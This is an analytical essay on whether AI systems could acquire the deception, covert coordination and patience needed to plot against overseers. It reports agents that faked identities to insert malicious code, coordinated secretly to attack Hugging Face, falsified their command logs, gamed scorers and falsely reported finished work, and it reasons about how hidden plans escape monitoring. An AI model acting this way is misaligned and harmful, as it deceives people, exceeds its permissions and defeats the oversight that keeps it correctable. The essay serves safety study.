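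Auditors are harder to convince than the participants in the persuasion experiments, who chatted by text and had no particular reason to suspect a trick. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first 2026 study, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Auditors can check a claim against the records and come back the next day with more questions. They also know the subject, and in the 2026 experiments AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The effect of a conversation also faded in the 2025 experiments, where 36% to 42% of the change in people's views remained after a month.

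### Deceiving someone who investigates

Hiding a warehouse for a year means getting past every check. If GPT-4's 71.46% success rate against a forewarned burglar were its chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it would pass all ten about 3% of the time. At its 99.16% success rate on the simpler tasks, it would pass all ten about 92% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, because an auditor who finds one inconsistency will look harder, while one who has found nothing for years may stop looking carefully. Even so, a model that can usually deceive someone once may still be very bad at maintaining a deception over many checks.

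Existing tests provide little evidence on whether skill at deception comes with general ability. Shi and colleagues found that all 50 of the deception-related benchmarks they examined tested whether models make things up, but only 18% tested whether they leave out something important. Three touched on statements that are true but misleading. The supply manager would probably rely on omissions and misleading truths, since its auditors could check an invented fact against the company's records. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Fan and others, which found that larger models were more likely to change their behaviour when they recognised a test. That hints at a link with general ability, but the finding is about what the models tended to do, not how well they could fool somebody who was looking for deception. AI developers and government institutes also publish assessments, mostly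 in artificial settings, of whether models can act without their overseers noticing.

Something closer to a real test happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute gave AI models a fictional cybersecurity challenge with their usual safety filters off and access to the open internet. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, which Greenblatt described to Patel, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reports that Anthropic confirmed the agent was its own.

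The agent looked into the people who ran the project and created several fake identities. One claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and another expressed thanks for this supposedly independent review. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The project's maintainer recognised the malicious code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

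Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute said the deception arose as the agent kept looking for ways to complete its task, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026). Soares's *Deep deceptiveness* had predicted that ordinary problem-solving could lead to deception in roughly this way. Shkolnikov's objection applies only in part, because the evaluators set the goal of completing the challenge but did not supply the plan to fool the maintainer. The agent may have picked up the idea from accounts of human fraud in its training data, which would matter much more to someone asking whether AI invents deceptive strategies than to the maintainer.

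It isn't clear how far the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that the agent first considered that the whole internet might be a simulation, and later concluded that the site hosting the project was probably real. The institute couldn't establish exactly when the agent recognised that it was dealing with people, so it may have thought some of its deception was part of an exercise. The institute identified no unauthorised actions in the other 112 runs, but this doesn't show that the agents in those runs were unable to deceive, since they may not have tried.

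The evidence about competence is mixed. The agent made a plan with several parts, used its false identities to support one another, and changed its approach when someone became suspicious. That involves much more than choosing which room to show a burglar. But the plan failed when one person read the code. The agent's fake reviewers could vouch for the code, but they couldn't change what was in it. A better liar might have done no better with the same code, so the failure is weak evidence about how well the agent lied.

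The agent was also deceiving a stranger, not the people in charge of it. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, probably more because of weak monitoring than skilful concealment. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of receiving an alert, and it has since promised monitoring designed to catch such behaviour earlier. In its reasoning logs, which the institute's staff could read, the agent described its efforts to make the fake reviews look independent. An auditor with access to those logs would have needed no special talent to discover the plot.

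The incident can't show whether this kind of deception improves with general ability. The institute gave seven models the same challenge but designed it to test hacking, and only Mythos 5 is known to have used fake identities to fool people.

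## Can AI agents coordinate in secret or wait for the right moment?

AI agents can coordinate without permission. In July 2026, hundreds of them did so for days and broke into another company before the people responsible for them understood what was happening. It is less clear that they could do this while somebody was trying to catch them, and there is even less evidence that they could wait months or years for an opportunity.

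### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep every agent isolated, but they all had access to the same store of software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message in the store asking for help, and other agents found it and replied.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, later spent six days at OpenAI with Greenblatt, investigating what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by Redwood Research and METR, reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report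 says the agents obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents wanted to pass their tests. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. An AI classifier judged that, of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

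The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents worked together better than they understood the test. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the newer agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. One tried to put off its experiment for two hours, then apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

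The agents also made a lot of mistakes. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and triggered something nobody wanted. The agents still got into Hugging Face, perhaps because hundreds of them were trying and only a few had to succeed. This counts against the earlier commenter's hope that careless AIs would be hopeless conspirators.

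### Where did the teamwork come from?

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool that lets an agent launch a few helpers and divide a job among them. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this training and began to look for collaborators even when the tool was switched off. In May 2026, for example, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package store. Other agents found notes like this and added their own.

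This looks like redirected competence, since the agents had learned teamwork for approved jobs and used it for something else. But they then practised unapproved teamwork too, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced their use of improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model that carried out most of the attack, unauthorised communication stayed about equally common throughout, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A defender of the distinct-skills view could therefore say that the agents were good at unauthorised cooperation because training had accidentally taught them to do it.

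However, the agents had learned more than one fixed trick. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package store, which erased the old messages, but two days later the agents found a different way to communicate. Unlike the official tool, the new board connected about 1,200 agents that had many different tasks and no common manager. When the board became crowded, two agents separately thought of setting up a personal mailbox, and others copied the idea. After the accidental impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had published keys for this purpose.

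People invented mailboxes and digital signatures long ago, and the models' pre-training data must have covered both. But the agents still had to recognise that they needed these tools and get others to use them.

It's likely that training in teamwork taught the agents to cooperate, accidental rewards made them readier to do it without permission, and general knowledge helped them adapt. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed, because the investigators didn't study the training and couldn't run the research model. OpenAI could find out more by training two copies of a model with the official tool and removing every improvised exchange from the training of one copy. If that copy still set up a message board when it got stuck, it didn't need practice in improvised exchanges to do so.

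### Did the agents keep their cooperation secret?

These agents cooperated without permission, but most of them made little effort to hide it from people. Their messages were stored on OpenAI's own system, mostly in abbreviated English, and the agents discussed their plans openly in reasoning logs that OpenAI could read.

According to OpenAI, its staff saw signs that agents were communicating. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were exchanging messages through the package store, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of the store, and OpenAI shut it down. But the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not yet understand how important the messages were, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. It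 did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

It is as if several copies of the supply manager kept their private notes in an unlocked filing cabinet. An employer who never opened it would be just as surprised as if the notes had been written in a perfect code, though only the code would show any skill at secrecy.

The agents tried to deceive machines. At least 20% of those the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying the record of at least one command. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Agents also labelled malicious material on Hugging Face with bland, misleading descriptions. OpenAI says none of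 the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered results in the records OpenAI gave them. The two reports may refer to different logs.

The investigators found between three and six agents that considered warning a human about the attack, but none that tried. This matters for takeover because human conspiracies often fail when a member informs on the others. But it is evidence about the agents' propensity, since they could have looked for a way to report the attack and chose not to.

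The investigators may have missed activity that was better hidden. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. More generally, agents that hid their cooperation successfully wouldn't appear in anyone's report, so the known cases tend to make AI look worse at secrecy than it is.

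### Cooperation without messages

Language models can coordinate without sending any messages for overseers to intercept. Economists have long studied this behavior, called tacit collusion, in companies that keep prices high without ever discussing it, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each copy received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told the copies to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or telling them that their competitor was an AI. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

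In the main experiment, each unit costs 1 to make, and the number of units that firm 1 sells depends on its own price, *p*₁, and its rival's, *p*₂:

units sold = 100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

A firm therefore sells more if it charges less, and less if its rival does. If both firms compete fully, they charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 each per round. If they act like a single monopolist, they charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7 each. But a firm whose rival charges 1.92 can cut its own price to about 1.66 and earn 41.2 in that round. If the rival then competes fully for the rest of the game, the firm that cut its price gains about 7.4 in one round but loses about 11.5 in every later one, so it is worse off by the second round.

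Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices were above the competitive level with both. The average was 1.69 when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Instructions that stressed profit instead led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 with the profit instructions, and its median price was about 1.72. In a 2025 follow-up study, the researchers found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

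The researchers also looked at why prices stayed high. Each copy wrote plans for its next turn, and the plans that mentioned a price war were nearly always about avoiding one. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the games and replaced a copy's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the copy set substantially higher prices. On average, the copies also responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices over several rounds, which is how firms discourage one another from undercutting.

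These were ordinary commercial models, and the experimenters gave them no training in collusion, so the result favours the redirected-competence view. But the study doesn't show that better models collude more. The researchers tried several weaker models as the only firm in a market, and didn't test them in pairs because none reliably found the most profitable price.

Collusion also depends on how many agents there are and how similar they are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models that gave future profits a lot of weight charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The markup was 36% with three models, 11% with four and 3% with five. Models that gave future profits different weights colluded less. Adding a simpler program that learns what prices to set by trial and error prevented lasting collusion, because it couldn't interpret the language models'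 price signals. In the Hugging Face incident, about 95% of the agents were copies of the same model, which may have made cooperation easier. Overseers might therefore make collusion harder by using several different kinds of AI.

But a price is a simple signal. Agents can use it to encourage rivals to keep prices high, and they can sometimes agree on a little more than that without talking. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided up the market between them. A takeover would require agents to agree on who does what and when, and to change the plan when something goes wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed tens of thousands of messages and files to do that, and still got in one another's way. The price-setting models also wrote down their reasons for keeping prices high, so they weren't hiding anything.

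### What waiting takes

A system that planned to act years from now would need the ability to stay coherent, plan far ahead and give up early gains. It would also need a goal that made the wait worthwhile, which is a propensity rather than an ability. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can stay coherent.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before an AI's chance of completing it falls to a given level. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50% chance of success and about 3 hours for 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few that long.

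An AI plotting in secret would need much better than an 80% chance of avoiding mistakes. Extending METR's fitted curve through the two figures suggests that Mythos Preview would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less. This estimate is very rough because the 16-hour figure is a minimum and the curve may not hold so far from the data.

Also, the horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how patient an AI can be, and the AI may finish much sooner. A task can take 16 hours because it is difficult, whereas a system waiting for the right moment might have almost nothing to do for a year except avoid giving itself away.

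Simulated businesses come closer to the supply manager's job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than a human volunteer, but every model failed in some runs. A model might misread a delivery date, try to sell goods that hadn't arrived, and never recover. In one run, a model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

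Later models did better. Andon Labs' second version lasts a simulated year and starts each model with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on task for the whole year and finished with about $8,000 on average, far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good player could make. It also lied to suppliers and, in a version with several competing machines, got its rivals to fix prices.

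Real customers are harder to deal with. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, but employees could still talk them into foolish deals. An AI this easy to persuade might also be easy to talk out of a secret plan, and overseers would have more reason to try than the employees did.

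Memory helps agents stay coherent. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices in a market with no competitors, it settled on the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them between rounds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used notes to pass work on as their budgets ran out. But notes are risky for an agent that is plotting, because its overseers may read or delete them. If the supply manager wrote itself a reminder to seize the warehouses next year, the reminder would help it stick to its plan but would also give its overseers their best evidence of that plan.

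The board game Diplomacy tests how well a player can plan among rivals. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, so a good player may keep an alliance for years of game time and break it when that would do the most damage. In 2022, Meta built Cicero, an AI designed specifically for the game. It combined a language model trained on messages from human games with a separate planning program, and over 40 online games it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.

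By 2025, general language models could play whole games of Diplomacy without special training. They used software from Alexander Duffy and colleagues, described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, that explains the board to a model and lists its legal moves. Larger models tended to do better. This is what the redirected-competence view predicts. But the models played against other models, so the results don't show whether they could match Cicero against people. Diplomacy players also expect betrayal, so a model doesn't have to hide that it might be plotting.

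The pricing experiments test whether models will give up an early gain. Fish and colleagues told some copies of GPT-4 that profit is always better sooner than later, which should make cutting the price more tempting. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The copies may have kept prices high out of habit, without considering the future. But they may also have been right to ignore the instruction. If a price cut would start a permanent price war, a rational firm would keep to the monopoly price as long as it valued the next round's profit at more than about 40% of this round's, and a mild preference for earlier profit wouldn't lower its valuation that far.

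The agents in the Hugging Face incident also held back. They had a way to produce their answers on the first night, but they spent days looking for a safe way to submit them, and their reason for waiting was mistaken. Waiting helps a plotting agent only if it can tell a good moment to act from a bad one. If the supply manager wrongly believed it was being audited, it might wait years for the audit to end.

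Those agents also had no reason to wait beyond the end of their test. To measure how well a model can wait, researchers would have to give it a goal that requires waiting. They could ask the supply manager to get a hidden order past an auditor on the last day of a long project, and offer it smaller gains along the way, some of which would make the auditor suspicious. A patient system would refuse the gains that would ruin the plan and accept the harmless ones, while a system that refused them all might only be cautious.

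### The chance of never slipping

A plan that depends on secrecy can fail because of one mistake. Suppose an AI has a 0.1% chance each day of doing something that reveals its plan, such as mentioning it in a report. If the slips are independent, its chance of going *n* days without one is:

(1 − 0.001)^*n*

If an AI hiding a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping each day, its chance of going 1,000 days without a slip is about 37%. If 100 copies share the plan for 30 days, the chance that none of them slips is only about 5%. For a 90% chance of no slips, each copy would have to slip less than about once in 28,000 days. This seems to be good news for the overseers, but it assumes that slips are independent and that people notice all of them, and both assumptions are doubtful.

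Copies of the same model are unlikely to make mistakes independently, because they have the same training and often react to the same situation in the same way. In the extreme case, they would all make mistakes on the same days, and the group would be no more likely to make one than a single copy. Its chance of getting through 30 days without a mistake would then be 97%.

We may also be wrong about how often the model slips. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.01% daily chance of slipping, or careless, with a 0.19% chance. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that 100 independent copies last 30 days without a slip rises from 5% to 37%, because copies of the careful model would probably last that long, while copies of the careless one almost certainly would not.

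| Assumption | One system, 1,000 days | 100 copies, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Slips are independent and people notice every one | 37% | 5% |
| The model is equally likely to be careful or careless | 53% | 37% |
| All copies slip on the same days | 37% | 97% |
| Slips are independent and people notice one in ten | 90% | 74% |

*Chance that nobody notices a slip, with an average daily slip rate of 0.1% for each copy*

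Shared mistakes can also make the plotters easier to catch. If every copy of the supply manager hides its notes in the same place, an auditor who finds one set knows where to look for the rest. The slip rate could also fall over time as agents warn one another about mistakes, as some did on the message board, or rise when overseers start asking questions.

The assumption that people notice every slip is even harder to defend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face constantly revealed their cooperation in their messages and reasoning. Staff saw some of it in May and more in June, but didn't recognise how serious it was. An overseer has to see a slip, understand it and act on it, and the agents benefited from failures at every stage. But a slip that people miss may stay in the logs. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it found message-board activity going back to May, so an AI that plans to wait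 for years could still be exposed by its old mistakes.

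## Does commercial training really leave these abilities out?

Developers may train some of the abilities an AI would need to plot against customers, even though customers don't pay for plotting. They reward teamwork, which is part of coordinating in secret, and they penalise lying. They may also reward concealment by accident, when a grader misses what a model has hidden. Each of the three abilities has some parts that training rewards deliberately, some that it rewards by accident, some that it penalises, and some that it neither rewards nor penalises.

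| | Covert coordination | Deception of overseers | Strategic patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded under another name | Dividing work among agents | Persuading customers, hiding a price limit from the other side | Finishing long projects, holding out for a better deal |
| Unrewarded | Recruiting agents that will keep a secret | Keeping up a false picture during an investigation | Doing nothing for months until conditions improve |
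| Penalised | Using unapproved channels, if developers notice | Lying to users, if developers notice | Working past a limit on length (probably) |
| Rewarded by accident | Using unapproved channels that raise a score | Making unfinished work look finished | Keeping up a cover story (a forecast) |

### Teamwork, bargaining and long projects

Some developers openly train models to work in teams. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, a model that splits up a job and creates helpers to do the parts. Only the orchestrator learns during this training. Kimi's product page lists a limit of 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles or workflow set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the next version raised this to 300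 helpers and 4,000 steps, though both sets of figures come from Moonshot itself.

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents at once, and sixteen copies of Claude once built a compiler together. When Zhang surveyed the field in May 2026, neither company had disclosed in its public documents whether it trained its models to coordinate. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack has since shown that OpenAI does.

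Such training would teach copies of the supply manager to divide a job, ask for help and combine their results. It would give them no reason to learn which other agents can keep a secret, or how to write a message that looks innocent to an auditor. But it may not discourage secret messages. Of the 84 works that Zhang catalogued, only two assign rewards or credit to individual messages. If a team is rewarded for the final result, training can reinforce any message that helped, including one that nobody approved.

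Negotiation comes closer to deception, because a negotiator has to keep a secret from someone who wants to know it. Language models can be bad at this. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that untrained agents often accepted poor offers within a few turns, revealed their price limits or exceeded their budgets to get a deal. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model acting as a buyer made an average opening offer of 96% of the most it would pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or stated its budget. After reinforcement learning, its average opening offer was 36% of the limit, and its opening messages no longer revealed the limit or the budget.

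Training can also produce more active strategies. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller that dealt with several buyers at once, each with a private budget. The seller learned to open with a high price and probe for the buyers who would pay most. These strategies also worked on budgets and bargaining styles the seller hadn't encountered in training.

The leaks are some evidence for the distinct-skills view, since a model that could write fluently couldn't keep a simple secret until somebody trained it to. But that model was small, and Liu's seller could use what it had learned on new opponents. These research experiments don't show how companies train their products, though a company that wants an AI to buy or sell for it has good reason to train it in a similar way.

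All of these agents bargain on someone's behalf. The buyer hides its price limit from the seller, but the person it is buying for knows the limit and can read every message. The seller wants a better price and isn't looking for a plot. If the supply manager learned to bargain this way, it would practice keeping secrets from suppliers but not from its employer.

Companies hire security testers to break into their systems, sometimes without warning the staff who watch for intruders. An AI trained for this work might learn to avoid detection, but it would still have to tell the client how it got in.

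Work that lasts for months is harder to turn into training. In the debate with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that developers could take jobs an AI has done badly, rebuild them as training tasks, and grade new attempts by what the engineer who asked for the work had wanted. He also expects some practice at unfamiliar tasks lasting a few days to carry over to longer ones.

Current training may teach models to hurry. Greenblatt wrote in the Redwood Research post that Claude Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. He guesses that training rewarded finishing early or penalized running out of room. Opus 4.6 kept going for longer, which he attributes mostly to its larger window.

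Customers want developers to fix this, so future models will probably be better at finishing long jobs. Training models to bargain also teaches them a little patience. The agents in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* learned to lower their demands more slowly, and to turn down a workable meeting time hoping for a better one. But they waited only a few turns before the conversation ended and they received a score, which a system waiting for a chance to take over would not get.

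### Does honesty training remove the ability to deceive?

Developers try to make their models honest. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, rules out deceptive statements. Patel quoted the constitution in the debate.

Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid some abilities altogether. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that an agent can be worth less because it is more capable. Grace's examples of abilities that could be a liability include lying smoothly, switching between personas and hacking. People trust one another partly because they can't fully control what their faces reveal, and can't become someone else after five years of kindness. Similarly, a client might prefer a human accountant who couldn't hack the client's accounts to an AI that could.

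If she is right, the market actively discourages these abilities. But customers can't easily tell whether a model is unable to lie or just doesn't, so a developer can probably win their trust by changing the model's behaviour, which costs less than finding a way to remove the ability. Customers also want different things. A security firm pays for the same hacking skill that worries the accountant's client, and one model may serve both.

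Honesty training mostly makes a model less inclined to deceive, and the model can still keep the ability. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over groceries for up to six rounds. Each side had a private price limit. In some games one side knew both limits, and another model rated how honest that side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both limits, meaning they usually misled the other side without lying outright. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price".

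A change of role was enough to bring out misleading behaviour in models whose developers want them to be honest. This doesn't show that honesty training failed, because people expect some bluffing when they bargain, and developers may be content to allow it.

The models weren't very good at profiting from it, though. In theory, the side that knows both limits should get most of the benefit from a deal. But when Opus 4.7 was a seller with this advantage, it got 28% of the available gain, while the uninformed buyer got 69%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side tended to give way to the other side's ambitious offers, and that its misleading claims weren't credible enough to move the price. So a model may be quite willing to mislead but not yet do it well.

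They also trained a small public model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for bargaining profit. As a seller, it raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gap between the two limits, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price was higher than the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money.

But the extra profit didn't necessarily come from better lies. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its messages stayed bland and friendly while its offers became much more aggressive. The experiment suggests that a profit motive can make a model less honest, but it is weaker evidence that the motive makes a model a skilful liar.

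### How training might reward concealment by accident

Greenblatt's account of how training could teach models to hide their cheating has five steps, and the evidence for them gets weaker as it goes on:

1. Graders reward work that looks good. If work is hard to check, a polished report on an unfinished job may score as well as a finished job. Greenblatt has often seen models oversell their work, but he is inferring that grading is the main cause.
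2. Developers notice some of the cheating and train it away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, used to write the answers to tests directly into its code. Greenblatt says that such blatant cheating has become less common since early 2025.
3. Training reinforces the cheating that developers miss. OpenAI found that this had happened with its agents' improvised message channels, but nobody outside the companies knows how common it is.
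4. Developers begin to train models on real work, where they may not discover cheating until long afterwards. This is a forecast, though Greenblatt considers it likely because such training would also make models more useful.
5. Models learn to cover up their cheating for longer and under closer scrutiny. This is also a forecast.

Suppose the supply manager leaves a warehouse half built and hides this in its monthly report. The employer gives the report full marks, and the developer uses those marks in training. A year later an inspector finds the warehouse, and the developer trains the next version not to hide things in reports. That version might learn to tell the truth about warehouses. But if it hides a problem during training and fools the inspector as well as the employer, that attempt gets full marks instead of a penalty.

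Researchers have tested this idea in controlled experiments. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models only to change people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward didn't distinguish good methods of persuasion from bad ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found the same problem in three tasks, including sales and social media, where deception rose sharply alongside small gains in performance. *Moloch's Bargain* also warns that little prevents developers from optimising models for sales or online engagement.

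These experiments show the cause more clearly than Greenblatt's observations, because the researchers chose the rewards. But more falsehood doesn't always mean more skill at deception. The persuasion study traces some of the fabrication to hallucination, in which a model makes something up without aiming to mislead. It also found that combining better instructions, a stronger starting model and a reward that took the methods into account made models both better behaved and more persuasive.

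In early 2026 Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie in their ordinary reports. But he once required a model to declare that it had completed a whole checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes did so falsely. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model might blame a nonexistent shortage of time. Such excuses often worked on AI reviewers, whereas a hint from a human user was usually enough to make the model do the work. If AI reviewers are as easy to fool during training, models may be getting practice at deceiving the overseers that companies will increasingly rely on.

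### Could punishment teach honesty instead?

Patel compared models with children, who mostly become more honest when they are punished for stealing biscuits. He added that developers, unlike parents, can make millions of copies of a model, test whether it would misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching, and adjust it precisely. He also cited Anthropic's audits, in which models have become less willing to misbehave, though not steadily, while developers have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning.

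Greenblatt replied that the models probably recognise most of these audits as tests. Patel then asked how anyone could disprove a theory that treats good results as a bad sign. Greenblatt said that worse results would worry him more, so he does find good results somewhat reassuring. He had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. He thinks this has roughly happened, except that misbehaviour recently increased, for instance between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

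Rarer but more serious cases could mean that models are learning to cheat where nobody will notice, or that honesty training is working and more capable models do more damage when they lapse. Another result is less favorable to Patel. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

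A simple calculation shows when punishment would favour concealment. Suppose that successful cheating earns a model 1 point more than honest work, and that cheating costs it 4 points if the developer catches it. If the developer catches a share *q* of the cheating, the average benefit of cheating is:

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 4 = 1 − 5*q*

So cheating gains the model points on average only if the developer catches less than 20% of it. If the developer catches half of all crude cheating, the model loses an average of 1.5 points by cheating crudely, and training will discourage it. If the developer catches only 10% of well-hidden cheating, the model gains an average of 0.5 points from it, and training will favour it over honesty. But if the developer's methods improve enough to catch 30%, the model loses an average of 0.5 points, and training will favour honesty.

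Heavier penalties would also help, but false alarms would then punish honest work more heavily, and a model that is often punished for honest work has less reason to stay honest. The calculation also assumes that the model tries well-hidden cheating often enough for training to reinforce it. A model that learned early to be honest might never try it. Or, as Greenblatt acknowledged, a model might learn to cheat only on a few kinds of task, which could be fairly harmless.

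*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that using a lie detector to help grade a model's answers during training could make the model either more honest or better at escaping detection. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found less undetected deception in larger models when the detector was accurate, but detectors could raise too many false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of data.

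### Demand from outside commerce

Governments might also want these abilities. An intelligence service could use an AI that deceives people who are looking for deception, works with other agents in secret and waits years for an opportunity. Armed forces could use one that hides its plans from an enemy. Such organisations rarely publish what they train, so outsiders can't tell how much of this training they have done. They would still want the AI to be honest with its own commanders, but it would get practice against suspicious opponents, which few commercial jobs provide.

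Academic research is easier to document. Researchers have long studied games that reward bluffing and betrayal, and Meta built Cicero to play one of them. Safety researchers also create deceptive models to study. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention models that other researchers built to underperform deliberately on evaluations.

Amazon and a UK government grant for AI safety research funded the bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. The researchers wanted to find out whether training for profit makes models dishonest, which required training some dishonest models. Each training run took no more than a day on eight specialised processors. The researchers have published their code and bargaining scenarios, so other people could repeat the training even if no company saw a market for it.

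## How much does the neglect matter on each view?

Even if no company trains AI to hide a plan, AI may still become good at it later, as its general competence grows. The two views differ partly on how long this neglect would delay the ability. The delay is almost zero on the redirected-competence view, but on the distinct-skills view it could last until somebody trains the ability, on purpose or by accident.

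### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that:

ability = loading × general competence + targeted training

The loading here is the number of points an ability gains when general competence rises by one point. Factor studies measure something slightly different, how closely an ability follows the general factor across models, so their figures can't go straight into this formula. Targeted training is the number of points that dedicated practice adds. Suppose an AI needs a score of 10 in an ability to use it in a takeover, and that general competence is now 6 and rises by 1 point a year. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

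Without targeted training, an ability with a loading of 1 reaches 10 in 4 years. An ability with a loading of 0.8 gets there when general competence reaches 12.5, which takes 6.5 years. With a loading of 0.5, general competence has to reach 20, which takes 14 years.

| Loading | Score today | Years to reach 10 | Years if competence rises by 3 a year | Years with 4 points of targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
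| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 14 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | Never | Never | Never |

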